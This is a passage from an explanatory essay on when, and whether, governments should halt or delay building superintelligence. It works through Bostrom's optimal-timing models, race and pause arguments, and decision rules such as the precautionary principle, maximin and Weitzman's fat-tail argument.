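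Governments can prepare to halt AI development without halting it yet, as Barnett and Scher suggest with their Off Switch. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should want governments to go to great lengths to keep their options open. Preparation is a much smaller sacrifice than a halt, so it is worthwhile at a lower level of risk. But it has option value only if the government can recognise the danger in time and is willing to act.

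Waiting may also be worthless to a single company or country in a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals who are each trying to deploy very powerful AI first. In a simplified version of the argument, the first to deploy wins a prize *V* unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability *p* and costs each of them *D*. The value of deploying first is

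(1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*,

and the value of letting the rival deploy first is −*pD*. The difference is (1 − *p*)*V*, which does not depend on *D*. However terrible the catastrophe is, each rival does better by going first, because holding back doesn't prevent it.

This conclusion holds only if the rival would deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If one side's restraint leads the other to slow down, or gives it time to build a safer system, the risk falls and the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can choose restraint before the race begins. Both sides have reason to do so if the expected harm from a catastrophe is larger than the advantage of going first.

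Option value therefore exists mainly for a group that can make everyone wait. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving guesses that fewer than ten people, including the heads of AI companies and a couple of national leaders, would be enough to slow development if they agreed.

### Whether a halt would be permanent

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks that if everyone did wait, someone would start again. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace calls the stakes of over-regulating AI "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulating it. Badly designed rules will often just slow development by accident, which Grace considers a similarly small harm.

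Grace also thinks there is little risk that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time, since people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. On this view, opposing a halt because it might become permanent means accepting an urgent danger to avoid an unlikely loss. Grace suspects that people who worry about a permanent halt trust today's society too much and later societies, which could make the decision for themselves, too little.

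The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) takes the opposite view in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate existential risk. On this account, AI progress comes slowly from Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, and quickly from investment. The rapid progress of recent years disappears after adjusting for the growth in spending. Because investors are easily frightened, a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long period in which money and interest dry up, leaving only Moore's law to drive progress.

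The point about investors is reasonable, because a company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres can't leave them idle for five years and then carry on as before. But an AI winter is a delay, and the field recovered from slumps in the 1970s and the late 1980s. If chips kept improving, the cost of building superintelligence would keep falling until a smaller group of investors, or a government, could afford it. wolajacy says that Moore's law depends on the general progress of civilisation, and someone who expects that progress to stop as well has a stronger case.

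Politics might keep AI development stopped for longer than economics would. The American halt on funding risky virus experiments ended after three years, but many countries have banned human cloning for decades and show little sign of lifting the bans. Superintelligence would offer far larger profits and military advantages than cloning, which would increase the pressure to lift a ban but would also be a reason to make it hard to lift.

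A long halt can lose much of a technology's value even if it isn't permanent. In the earlier example, if each year of waiting loses 5% of the remaining value, waiting up to 15 years to learn whether the technology is safe is better than permitting it now. Suppose instead that legislators have a 5% chance of lifting the ban each year, and that they know whether the technology is safe by the time they lift it. The ban has less than a 1% chance of lasting a century, which supports Grace's view that "forever" is unlikely. But it lasts 20 years on average, and its expected value is about 8.8, only slightly more than the 8 from permitting the technology now.

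Grace's claim that stopping too much does only "minuscule" harm is also much easier to defend if future people count than on a person-affecting view, because a 20-year delay would deprive most 80-year-olds of any chance of new treatments.

A law with an expiry date would make a permanent halt less likely, though it wouldn't bring investors back. Public money might, if a government wanted to restart development after private funding had collapsed. In the original example, where the truth comes out within a year, someone who rejects waiting must believe there is more than a 53% chance that nobody would ever restart. An argument that a pause would probably cause an AI winter does not establish a chance that high of a permanent halt.

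## Calculate how long to wait before building superintelligence

If some delay is worthwhile, its best length depends on how quickly researchers can reduce the danger, what people lose while they wait, and whose lives count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the paper that compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, Bostrom calculates the best delay for people alive today under many different assumptions.

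### Build now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Bostrom assumes the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). In the model, everyone dies immediately if the launch fails, but if it succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

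Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone, *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life before and after. A constant death rate *m* gives a life expectancy of 1/*m*, so never launching is worth *q*₀/*m*₀, and launching now is worth (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better for the average person when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

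| Years left after a successful launch | Quality of life afterwards | Launching helps if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | Same as now | 97% |
| 60 | Same as now | 33% |
| 60 | Twice as good | 67% |
| 60 | Ten times as good | 93% |

Much of the criticism has focused on the 97% figure. The model shows only that, on these assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%. Bostrom told one critic that it is not meant to show that a risk that high is "acceptable". The model does not account for who gains and who loses, and it counts a person's thousandth year as worth as much as their fiftieth. It also leaves out the option of launching later.

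### Wait while the risk is falling

Suppose that safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe at launch, *p*, at a continuous rate *k*. If the risk today is *p*₀, then after *t* years it is

*p* = *p*₀e^(−*kt*).

Consider what another year of waiting does for the average person, leaving quality of life aside. They live through that year, which is a gain of 1. The risk at launch falls by about *kp*, and a successful launch gives them 1/*m*₁ years, so they also gain *kp*/*m*₁. But they have a chance *m*₀ of dying during the year and missing the launch, which would have given them (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years on average. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains only just match the loss:

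1 + *kp*/*m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

Solving for *p* gives the risk at which to launch:

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀).

Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, so *k* is 10%. If people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, *m*₀ is 2.5% and *m*₁ is about 0.07%. The first year of waiting gains each person an expected 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,400 = 71 years and loses them 0.025 × 0.5 × 1,400 = 17.5, so it is well worth waiting. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and people who die while waiting miss a better chance of a long life. The gain and loss are equal when the risk reaches 19%, after about nine years.

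If *k* is only 1%, the first year of waiting gains 8 years but loses 17.5, so people alive today would do best to launch at once, even with a 50% chance of dying. Very fast progress also leads to an early launch, because the danger is soon gone. If the risk started at 50% and safety work removed 90% of the remaining risk every year, the best wait by Bostrom's calculation would be 1.7 years. The best wait is longest when progress is slow but still fast enough to be worth waiting for.

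Assuming a constant death rate makes these waiting times too short. A rate of 2.5% a year gives the average person 40 more years, but only about 0.75% of people die each year (62 million out of about 8.2 billion), because most people are not yet old. With 0.75% in the formula, people alive today should wait until the risk is about 6%, which takes about 21 years. At a *k* of 1%, the first year of waiting would gain 8 years and lose only about 5, so they should not launch at once after all. The right figures lie between these and the earlier ones, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they get older.

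### When only humanity's survival counts

Now consider a planner who cares only whether humanity survives. Individual deaths no longer count as a cost of waiting, because new generations replace the people who die. The cost is the background risk, *b*, that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or some other disaster destroys humanity first. Suppose that *b* is 0.1% a year and that a successful launch removes it. The chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

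e^(−*bt*)(1 − *p*).

Another year of waiting lowers this chance by a share *b* of (1 − *p*), through the background risk, and raises it by *kp*, through safer technology. The planner should launch when the two are equal:

*p* = *b*/(*b* + *k*).

If *k* is 10%, this is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. Starting from 50%, the risk takes about 39 years to fall that far. Binder reaches the same rule in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), an Effective Altruism Forum post that Bostrom cites.

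The table compares the launch dates, using Bostrom's death rates for the third column.

| Launch date | Risk at launch | Average years left for people alive today | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 | 50% |
| In nine and a half years | 19% | 900 | 80% |
| In 39 years | 1% | 545 | 95% |

The two planners agree about every fact in this example. Someone who wants the best for people alive today would launch with a 19% chance of extinction. Someone who wants humanity to last would wait another thirty years, which would reduce the life expectancy of each person now living by about 355 years. They choose differently because the first planner counts a 2.5% yearly death rate against waiting, while the second counts only the 0.1% background risk. If *k* is 1%, the first would launch immediately and the second would wait about 170 years.

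The second planner's answer depends heavily on the background risk, *b*, which nobody knows. If *b* is 1% a year, the planner should launch when *p* has fallen to 9%, after 17 years. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues more generally that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others combined, and tends to raise it if not. According to the paper, synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology will probably add to the other risks. The paper also notes that *p* might not fall steadily, since a war or a stock of unused computing power could make AI more dangerous during the delay.

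Binder uses the same formula to warn that a government afraid of being destroyed in a war will set *b* to its own chance of destruction, which may be much larger than humanity's. It would then accept a risk from superintelligence that is far too high for everyone else.

Bostrom's earlier work supports the second planner. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) calculates that, for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because there could be people for billions of years. But Bostrom accepts in the same paper that anyone who counts only existing people has much more reason to hurry. The 2026 paper develops this point, so it doesn't necessarily mean that he has changed his mind.

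### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom next varies the assumptions about how much future life is worth to people. Some people care less about a year of life the further off it is, which economists call pure time preference. Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. And most people don't value every extra year equally, so few would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. The table adds these assumptions one at a time and shows the best wait after each addition.

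| Assumption | 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| People discount future years at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after the launch is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Extra years are also worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

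Discounting the future lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of the centuries that people might gain but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. But if life after the launch is much better than life now, discounting shortens the wait, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

The prospect of a better life after superintelligence shortens the wait only up to a point. If the risk of a failed launch starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a person should still wait about three and a half years, however good that life would be, because they get it only if the launch succeeds.

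For the last row, Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, which makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. This caution is fairly mild, and the best launch still comes at a 21% risk of extinction in the second column and 48% in the third. Someone who valued 1,400 years only twice as much as 40 would be far more careful, and would prefer never launching to launching now at any risk above 50%. That preference isn't obviously irrational, though it may sound strange, and no study has asked people to choose between lifespans like these with real stakes.

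### Priority for the worst off

Many people think a government should give extra weight to benefits for the badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this makes the best launch date earlier. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and many of them can't wait for better odds. On average, people in poor countries are younger than people in rich countries but can still expect slightly fewer remaining years.

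Bostrom agrees that one version of the view would instead make the best wait much longer. On this version, seventy years make a full life, so dying before seventy is a misfortune and living far beyond it is no great benefit. The young would then deserve priority, and they would have the most to lose from an early launch. But Bostrom suspects that people hold this view because old age today usually means pain and decline. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life to spend the rest in excellent health.

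Bostrom works out who is worst off if nobody launches superintelligence. But if a launch fails, every small child alive that day will be among the people with the shortest lives in history. A prioritarian who gives these children extra weight because their lives would be so short has a reason to delay that Bostrom's calculation leaves out. The argument for haste also assumes that poor people would get the new treatments, but ordinary medicines have often taken decades to reach them.

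### Get there quickly, then pause

The calculation so far uses a constant rate of decline in risk throughout the wait. Bostrom's advice to move quickly and then pause comes from a model in which the risk falls fastest just after developers have a finished system to study, then more slowly as they run out of easy problems.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the capability arrives in five years, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After that, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, by 25% over the following year, by 5% a year for five more years, and by 2% a year from then on. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years after the system is finished, and by less than a quarter over the next five years. The table applies this schedule to a risk that starts at 50%.

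| Plan | Years until launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the capability at the usual pace and launch | 5 | 39% |
| Reach it at the usual pace, then pause for 1.3 years | 6.3 | 20% |
| Reach it immediately, then pause for 1.3 years | 1.3 | 26% |
| Reach it immediately and launch | 0 | 50% |

The second plan is best for people alive today if developers can't change when the capability arrives, and the third is best if they can speed it up. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The third plan carries a higher risk of extinction than the second, but it comes out ahead in Bostrom's calculation because the benefits arrive five years sooner. At a starting risk of 80%, hurrying no longer helps, and the best launch date is about two years after the capability would have arrived anyway.

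The short pause also depends on whose lives count. If the capability arrived today with a 50% risk, a planner who cared only about humanity's survival and faced a 0.1% background risk would wait about 78 years on the same schedule, until the capability's risk was below 5%.

Developers also have to carry out the pause. If they hurry and then find that they can't stop, they will have followed the fourth plan, the most dangerous of all. Bostrom thinks that a company ahead of its rivals could spend its lead on extra precautions, but he estimates that present leads are a few months, much less than 1.3 years. A longer pause would need an agreement or a government order, and Bostrom lists many ways those could fail. Someone who doubts that anyone will enforce the pause therefore has good reason to reject hurrying too.

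Tests could help developers decide when to end the pause. Bostrom imagines a system whose risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Developers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its current risk. Such tests can expose a very risky system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

When developers can test the system, they should launch sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. If the capability exists from the start and progress slows to 5% a year after the early gains, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another scenario, testing makes the average launch two years earlier and raises the average risk slightly, because developers don't hold back safe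 systems for as long. Testing makes people better off in all eight scenarios, but by less than 4%. The benefit also depends on developers heeding failed tests, which is hard for a company in a race.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year people use it. A planner can run the AI for as long as they like and then switch it off for good, which ends both the growth and the danger.

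The stopping rule comes from comparing the gain and loss from one more year. Running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10%. It also adds a 1% chance of losing everything, and people value a year of life at several times what they consume in it. If that multiple is *v*, the planner should stop when

0.01 × *v* = 0.1,

which means when *v* reaches 10. Jones estimates that it is about 6 in the United States today. It increases as people get richer, because more money adds less to their lives while the lives themselves become more valuable.

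How long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly *v* rises. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's well-being, the planner stops after 40 years, when *v* reaches 10. By then people are 55 times as rich and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should never switch the AI on, because the stopping point falls to 5 and *v* is already higher than that.

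Many economists think the second assumption about well-being is closer to the truth, which makes growth alone a poor reason to accept a large risk of extinction. Longer life is a much better reason. As Bostrom notes, Jones finds that people should tolerate far more total risk if AI also lowers the ordinary death rate. Another healthy decade may be worth nearly as much as the last one, whereas a second car adds less to someone's life than the first. A lower death rate also offsets the risk of extinction directly, since both are measured as chances of dying.

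In Jones's model, the danger lasts for as long as the AI runs, and the planner uses the AI first and stops later. In Bostrom's model, the danger comes at launch, so the planner waits before launching. If superintelligence is dangerous in both ways, a successful launch doesn't end the risk, and both waiting rules derived above allow a launch too early.

### Consent, children and future generations

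Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He proposes, as a minimum, that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A commenter on LessWrong similarly complained that the paper treats the patient's wishes as irrelevant to the surgery. Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the odds, as could whoever decides about AI. He also expects the decision process to be far from ideal, so it is useful to know which way to push.

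This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify acting on the result without people's agreement. Only 5% of Americans in the Future of Life Institute's survey wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, so requiring majority consent would probably mean waiting for now, even where Bostrom's formula gives no wait.

Häggström also doubts that people want to maximize their life expectancy. He thinks most would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom grants that people's stated preferences may differ from their interests. They may be mistaken about the odds, or care about things besides their own survival.

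They may care about their children, for example. Bostrom accepts that a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake. But younger people have parents and grandparents who will die soon, and might want an earlier launch for them, so the two effects roughly cancel. This seems right for relatives who are already alive, but it leaves out the wish to have grandchildren, or to leave something behind for people not yet born.

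The sharpest criticism on LessWrong concerned those unborn people. One commenter compared Bostrom's person-affecting view to the attitude of someone willing to kill others to avoid dying. If earlier generations had followed it, the commenter argued, they would have risked everything for even the slightest chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom had already told another commenter that the view may not be correct, but that it could be one of several ethical theories given some weight in a "moral parliament". On this approach, it makes sense to work out what each theory implies before combining them.

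How much weight it should get depends partly on what people value. A commenter who sympathised with Bostrom pointed to falling birth rates, and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked about human extinction in the simplest way did not find it uniquely bad. But a critic told Bostrom that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. Both are probably right, since most people care much more about those now living but still care whether humanity survives.

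Even a little concern for future generations makes the best launch date much later. One commenter tested this by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the earlier example, with a 50% risk and a *k* of 10%, that would reduce the average person's remaining years from about 900 to 810. They could then wait 20 years instead of nine and a half, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19% to 7%. The extra wait is this long because, near the best date for people alive today, waiting a little longer barely reduces their life expectancy.

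Bostrom had planned to analyse the best timing for reducing existential risk in the same paper, but he left it out because the text was getting too long, and he says he may never do it. Häggström finds this hard to excuse, since policymakers may read the half that exists and act on it. Bostrom warns in the paper that its results alone do not support any policy, but the people most likely to be swayed by a slogan about moving swiftly are unlikely to pay much attention to the warning.

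Another commenter compared a launch that has a 97% chance of killing everyone with a scheme that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The build-now-or-never model values the two equally because, as Bostrom notes, the probability of doom in the models can also stand for the share of the population that a launch would be expected to kill. Nearly everyone would find the scheme monstrous, yet it is better than the launch for anyone who cares about the future, since the survivors could have children.

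Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to advance, even when the numbers are the same, and that the scheme would also be grossly unequal. If the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to governments, the first reason helps defend a government that merely permits superintelligence, but it does little to defend the company that launches it.

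### If people would not live to 1,400

Several commenters called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary. Some thought it too low, since a superintelligence might do far more than stop ageing. Others doubted that everyone would get the treatments, or pointed out that many people are repelled by the idea of living for centuries. Raising the figure changes little, because at 1,400 years the launch already outweighs the rest of a normal life, but lowering it changes the result a great deal. If a successful launch gave the average person 60 more years of life instead of 40, with a 50% risk and a *k* of 10%, people alive today should wait about 20 years, until the risk was below 7%. At a *k* of 1%, they should wait about 74 years instead of launching at once.

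The models also assume that the launch leads either to death or to a good life. One commenter thought a third outcome was likely, in which whoever controls the superintelligence uses it to dominate everyone else permanently. If some outcomes are worse than death, the highest acceptable risk is lower than any of the figures above, and nobody has a good way to estimate by how much.

Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom notes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for a safer launch with less risk of dying in the meantime than they now face over ten years. A critic complained that Bostrom's paper models safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom answered that progress against ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence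 might speed it up, which would be another reason to hold any pause as late as possible.

Both kinds of planner could therefore agree to spend more on research into ageing. If it succeeded, the research would help people alive today whether or not anyone ever builds superintelligence, and it would let them wait for superintelligence nearly as long as someone who cares only about humanity's survival would want.

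## Choose a decision rule when the probabilities are disputed

Every calculation of how long to wait depends on a probability of catastrophe, and informed people disagree widely about it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has put the chance of extinction below 0.01%, lower than the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In 2026, Irving put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 50%. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that David Krueger, who helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, considers extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will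 die.

These people are not all estimating the same thing. Amodei's figure includes disasters that people could survive, and Krueger's depends on what governments do. But the gap between 0.01% and near certainty is much too wide to come from definitions alone.

A government could average the estimates, but defensible methods of averaging can lead to opposite policies. Suppose the government trusts LeCun and Irving equally, and a ban is better than permission at any risk above 10%, as in the earlier example with a loss of 100 and a benefit of 10. The ordinary average of their estimates, 0.01% and 50%, is about 25%, so the government should ban the technology. But some forecasters prefer to average the odds, by multiplying them together and taking the square root. Odds of 1 to 9,999 and 1 to 1 then give about 1 to 100, which is a risk of about 1%, so the government should permit the technology.

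The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) sees no basis for saying whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Milton Friedman denied that this kind of uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices always imply some probability. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but the dogs can still face uncertainty.

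Sometimes a regulator needs to know only the upper and lower limits. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it. Sunstein thinks most regulatory problems have manageable limits like these, and that complete uncertainty is rare. For superintelligence, though, the published estimates lie on both sides of almost any threshold a government might use.

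### The precautionary principle

The best-known rule for dealing with unproven dangers is the precautionary principle, which has a weak form and a strong one. The weak form appears in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992 (reprinted in GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*). Under Principle 15, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

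The weak form of the precautionary principle rules out using scientific uncertainty as a reason to ignore calls for urgent action on AI. Opponents of regulation do this, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which applies the principle to AI under international law. But the weak form can't settle whether a government should ban superintelligence. It supports only cost-effective measures, and nobody can judge whether a ban is cost-effective without some idea of how likely the catastrophe is.

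The strong form shifts the burden of proof to the proponent of an activity. The Wingspread Declaration, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, officials and activists, does this and also calls for precautions even before scientists have fully established cause and effect. The 2025 statement on superintelligence has a similar structure because it demands scientific consensus.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of the principle forbids every option, including prevention, because every option carries some risk. A rule against building superintelligence before proving it safe would also rule out banning it before proving that the ban won't cause deaths through missed cures or leave humanity exposed to some other disaster. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.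 Many assume, for example, that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human interference.

Defenders of the principle have tried to repair it. The philosopher Daniel Steel requires a precaution to pass the same test used to justify it. If the test concerns only threats of extinction, building superintelligence may fail it while a ban passes, because slower medical progress doesn't make humanity extinct. This is a good answer unless the ban raises the chance of extinction in some other way, as Bostrom thinks it might.

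The verdict can also change with how many decisions a regulator considers together. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh applies Johanna Thoma's work on cumulative risks to this problem. Suppose a regulator must stop anything with more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each new AI model has a 0.5% chance. Every model passes. But the chance that at least one of twenty models causes a catastrophe is

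1 − 0.995²⁰ = 9.5%,

so the series as a whole fails. The principle doesn't specify which to judge, and Vredenburgh expects short-sighted politicians to choose a scope that lets development continue. A legislature has good reason to judge the whole series, because its law will apply to all of it. It could then set the limit for each model low enough to keep the total acceptable.

Sunstein's own proposal is narrower. He thinks it is reasonable to take strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. How far to go depends on how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and on what people lose by avoiding it. He lists AI as a possible application, but warns that eliminating all its worst cases would mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. His principle supports a pause or strict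 licensing more readily than a permanent ban, because either would give up less of those gains.

### Choose the least bad worst outcome

A more exact rule, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, the choice is B. This seems sensible if nobody knows the probabilities, but someone who knew that the chance of the bullet was one in ten million might well prefer A.

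The political philosopher John Rawls therefore recommended maximin only when people cannot assign reliable probabilities, they care very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the options they reject have outcomes they could hardly accept. In 2006 Gardiner turned these conditions into a principle, which he called the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, and added that the threat must be realistic.

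Extinction from AI is probably a realistic enough risk for the precautionary principle to apply. Hopster reports that scholars of the principle seem to agree on excluding far-fetched fantasies, and few would call this risk far-fetched when AI's own developers warn about it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement, quoted by Tan, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, questions whether there is enough scientific knowledge to trigger the principle for AI, but the principle is meant for unsettled science and would be useless if it applied only once the science was settled.

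The condition about probabilities is also fairly easy to accept, given the range of estimates. But it doesn't hold for someone who is confident that the risk lies between 20% and 60%. That person can use expected value instead, and should support a ban if the threshold is 10%. Extinction is also plainly an outcome that people could hardly accept.

The condition that people care very little about further gains is much harder to meet. Gardiner thought that climate policy met it because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Healthy young people can probably live well without superintelligence for decades, but old or ill people may have no other hope of surviving. On the earlier assumptions, stopping AI development would lead to 310 million more deaths over twenty years than a successful superintelligence would, and it would be strange to say that people care very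 little about preventing them.

A pause comes closer to meeting this condition than a permanent ban, because most people would still be alive to benefit later. So would a ban that exempts medical AI, if medical AI could find most of the cures. The condition is also easier to meet if we count future generations.

Rawls also says the chooser must be *sure* of the minimum. A ban on superintelligence doesn't guarantee that life will continue as it is now, because a war or pandemic could still destroy humanity, and a secret project could break the ban.

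Past uses of these conditions are another reason to apply them carefully. Gardiner thought that genetically modified crops met them, and the philosopher Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power. Sunstein remarks that both examples now look badly out of date. They show how people can underestimate what they would give up by avoiding the worst case, although neither technology threatened extinction in the way that superintelligence might.

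Economists often object that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely risk-averse. Sunstein rejects this objection where the probabilities are truly unknown, but accepts that it can apply when people know that all the plausible probabilities are tiny. He also describes a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and just as many lesser hazards, some of them 90% likely. If the society followed maximin, it might spend everything on one of the catastrophes and have nothing left for the likely hazards.

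*There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies to Gardiner that a handful of navigation practices together capture our intuitions about precaution better than his single principle does. According to Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025), the philosopher Martin Peterson goes further, arguing on mathematical grounds that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a decision rule.

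A related rule, minimax regret, gives more weight to missed benefits. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) discusses it alongside maximin. Regret is the difference between the result of an option and the result of the best option in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose worst-case regret is smallest. Banning a technology that would have been safe can produce a lot of regret, even if nothing gets worse.

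All these rules assume that people can at least list the possible outcomes. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) describes an argument by Simon Grant and John Quiggin for cases where they can't. If one option is well understood, the other involves many "unknown unknowns", and most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of only the known risks will make the unfamiliar option look safer than it is. Superintelligence is surely the less familiar option. But its supporters could reply that some surprises would be very pleasant, such as cures nobody has yet imagined.

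### Weitzman and very large losses

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009, in a paper about climate change, that expected value itself can require extreme caution. His argument depends on fat tails, which means that probabilities fall only slowly as the possible losses get larger. In a simplified version, a loss of 10 has a probability of 1/10, a loss of 100 has a probability of 1/100, and so on. The expected loss is

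10 × 1/10 + 100 × 1/100 + 1,000 × 1/1,000 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows without limit. If the probability fell by a factor of 100 at each step instead, the terms would be 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the total would be only about 1.1.

Weitzman expected fat tails because extreme events are rare, so there is never enough data to rule them out. He combined this with a common assumption in economics, that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. In his basic model, society should then be willing to give up almost everything to reduce the risk slightly.

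William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that this depends on an implausible view of how much people would pay to avoid tiny risks of ruin. For example, people don't spend most of their income on protection from asteroids. Robert Pindyck showed that the extreme conclusion disappears if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit. The expected loss is then finite, and thin tails can sometimes justify more spending than fat ones.

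On a person-affecting view, extinction limits the loss, since people can't lose more than everything they have. If the series above stops at a loss of one million, the expected loss is 6, and if it stops at one trillion, it is 12. Counting future generations raises the limit enormously. But superintelligence might also allow far more people to exist and live well, so the possible gains may have a fat tail too. We then can't get a clear answer from Weitzman's argument, because we would have to subtract one enormous and uncertain number from another. The argument is still a good reason not to ignore an outcome just because it is unlikely, since most of the expected loss may come from unlikely outcomes.

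### Rules that favour permission

Max More, a philosopher who helped found the transhumanist movement, proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. It treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable and requires people who want restrictions to justify them. Under the principle, governments should rely on science instead of popular fears, count the opportunities that would be lost to a restriction, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones.

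More's principle allows restrictions in proportion to the probability and size of the harm, but nobody can apply that test without a probability. If the experts can't agree on one, the restriction fails, because those who propose it have the burden of proof. The strong precautionary principle has the same weakness, except that it puts the burden on those who want to proceed, so the same disagreement blocks the technology.

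Thierer's rule of permissionless innovation lets people experiment with a new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it would do serious harm. The main argument for the rule is that people learn by trying things. Thierer says precautionary rules limit "beneficial learning opportunities".

Much of the evidence for this comes from past panics about media, including dime novels, comic books and video games. In 2013, Thierer also found no evidence that the internet was causing greater problems than earlier technologies had. These are good examples of exaggerated fears, but they provide little evidence about superintelligence, because a society that wrongly permitted comic books could have banned them later. Anyone applying the rule to superintelligence would have to decide whether the warnings from its own developers already make a compelling case for an exception.

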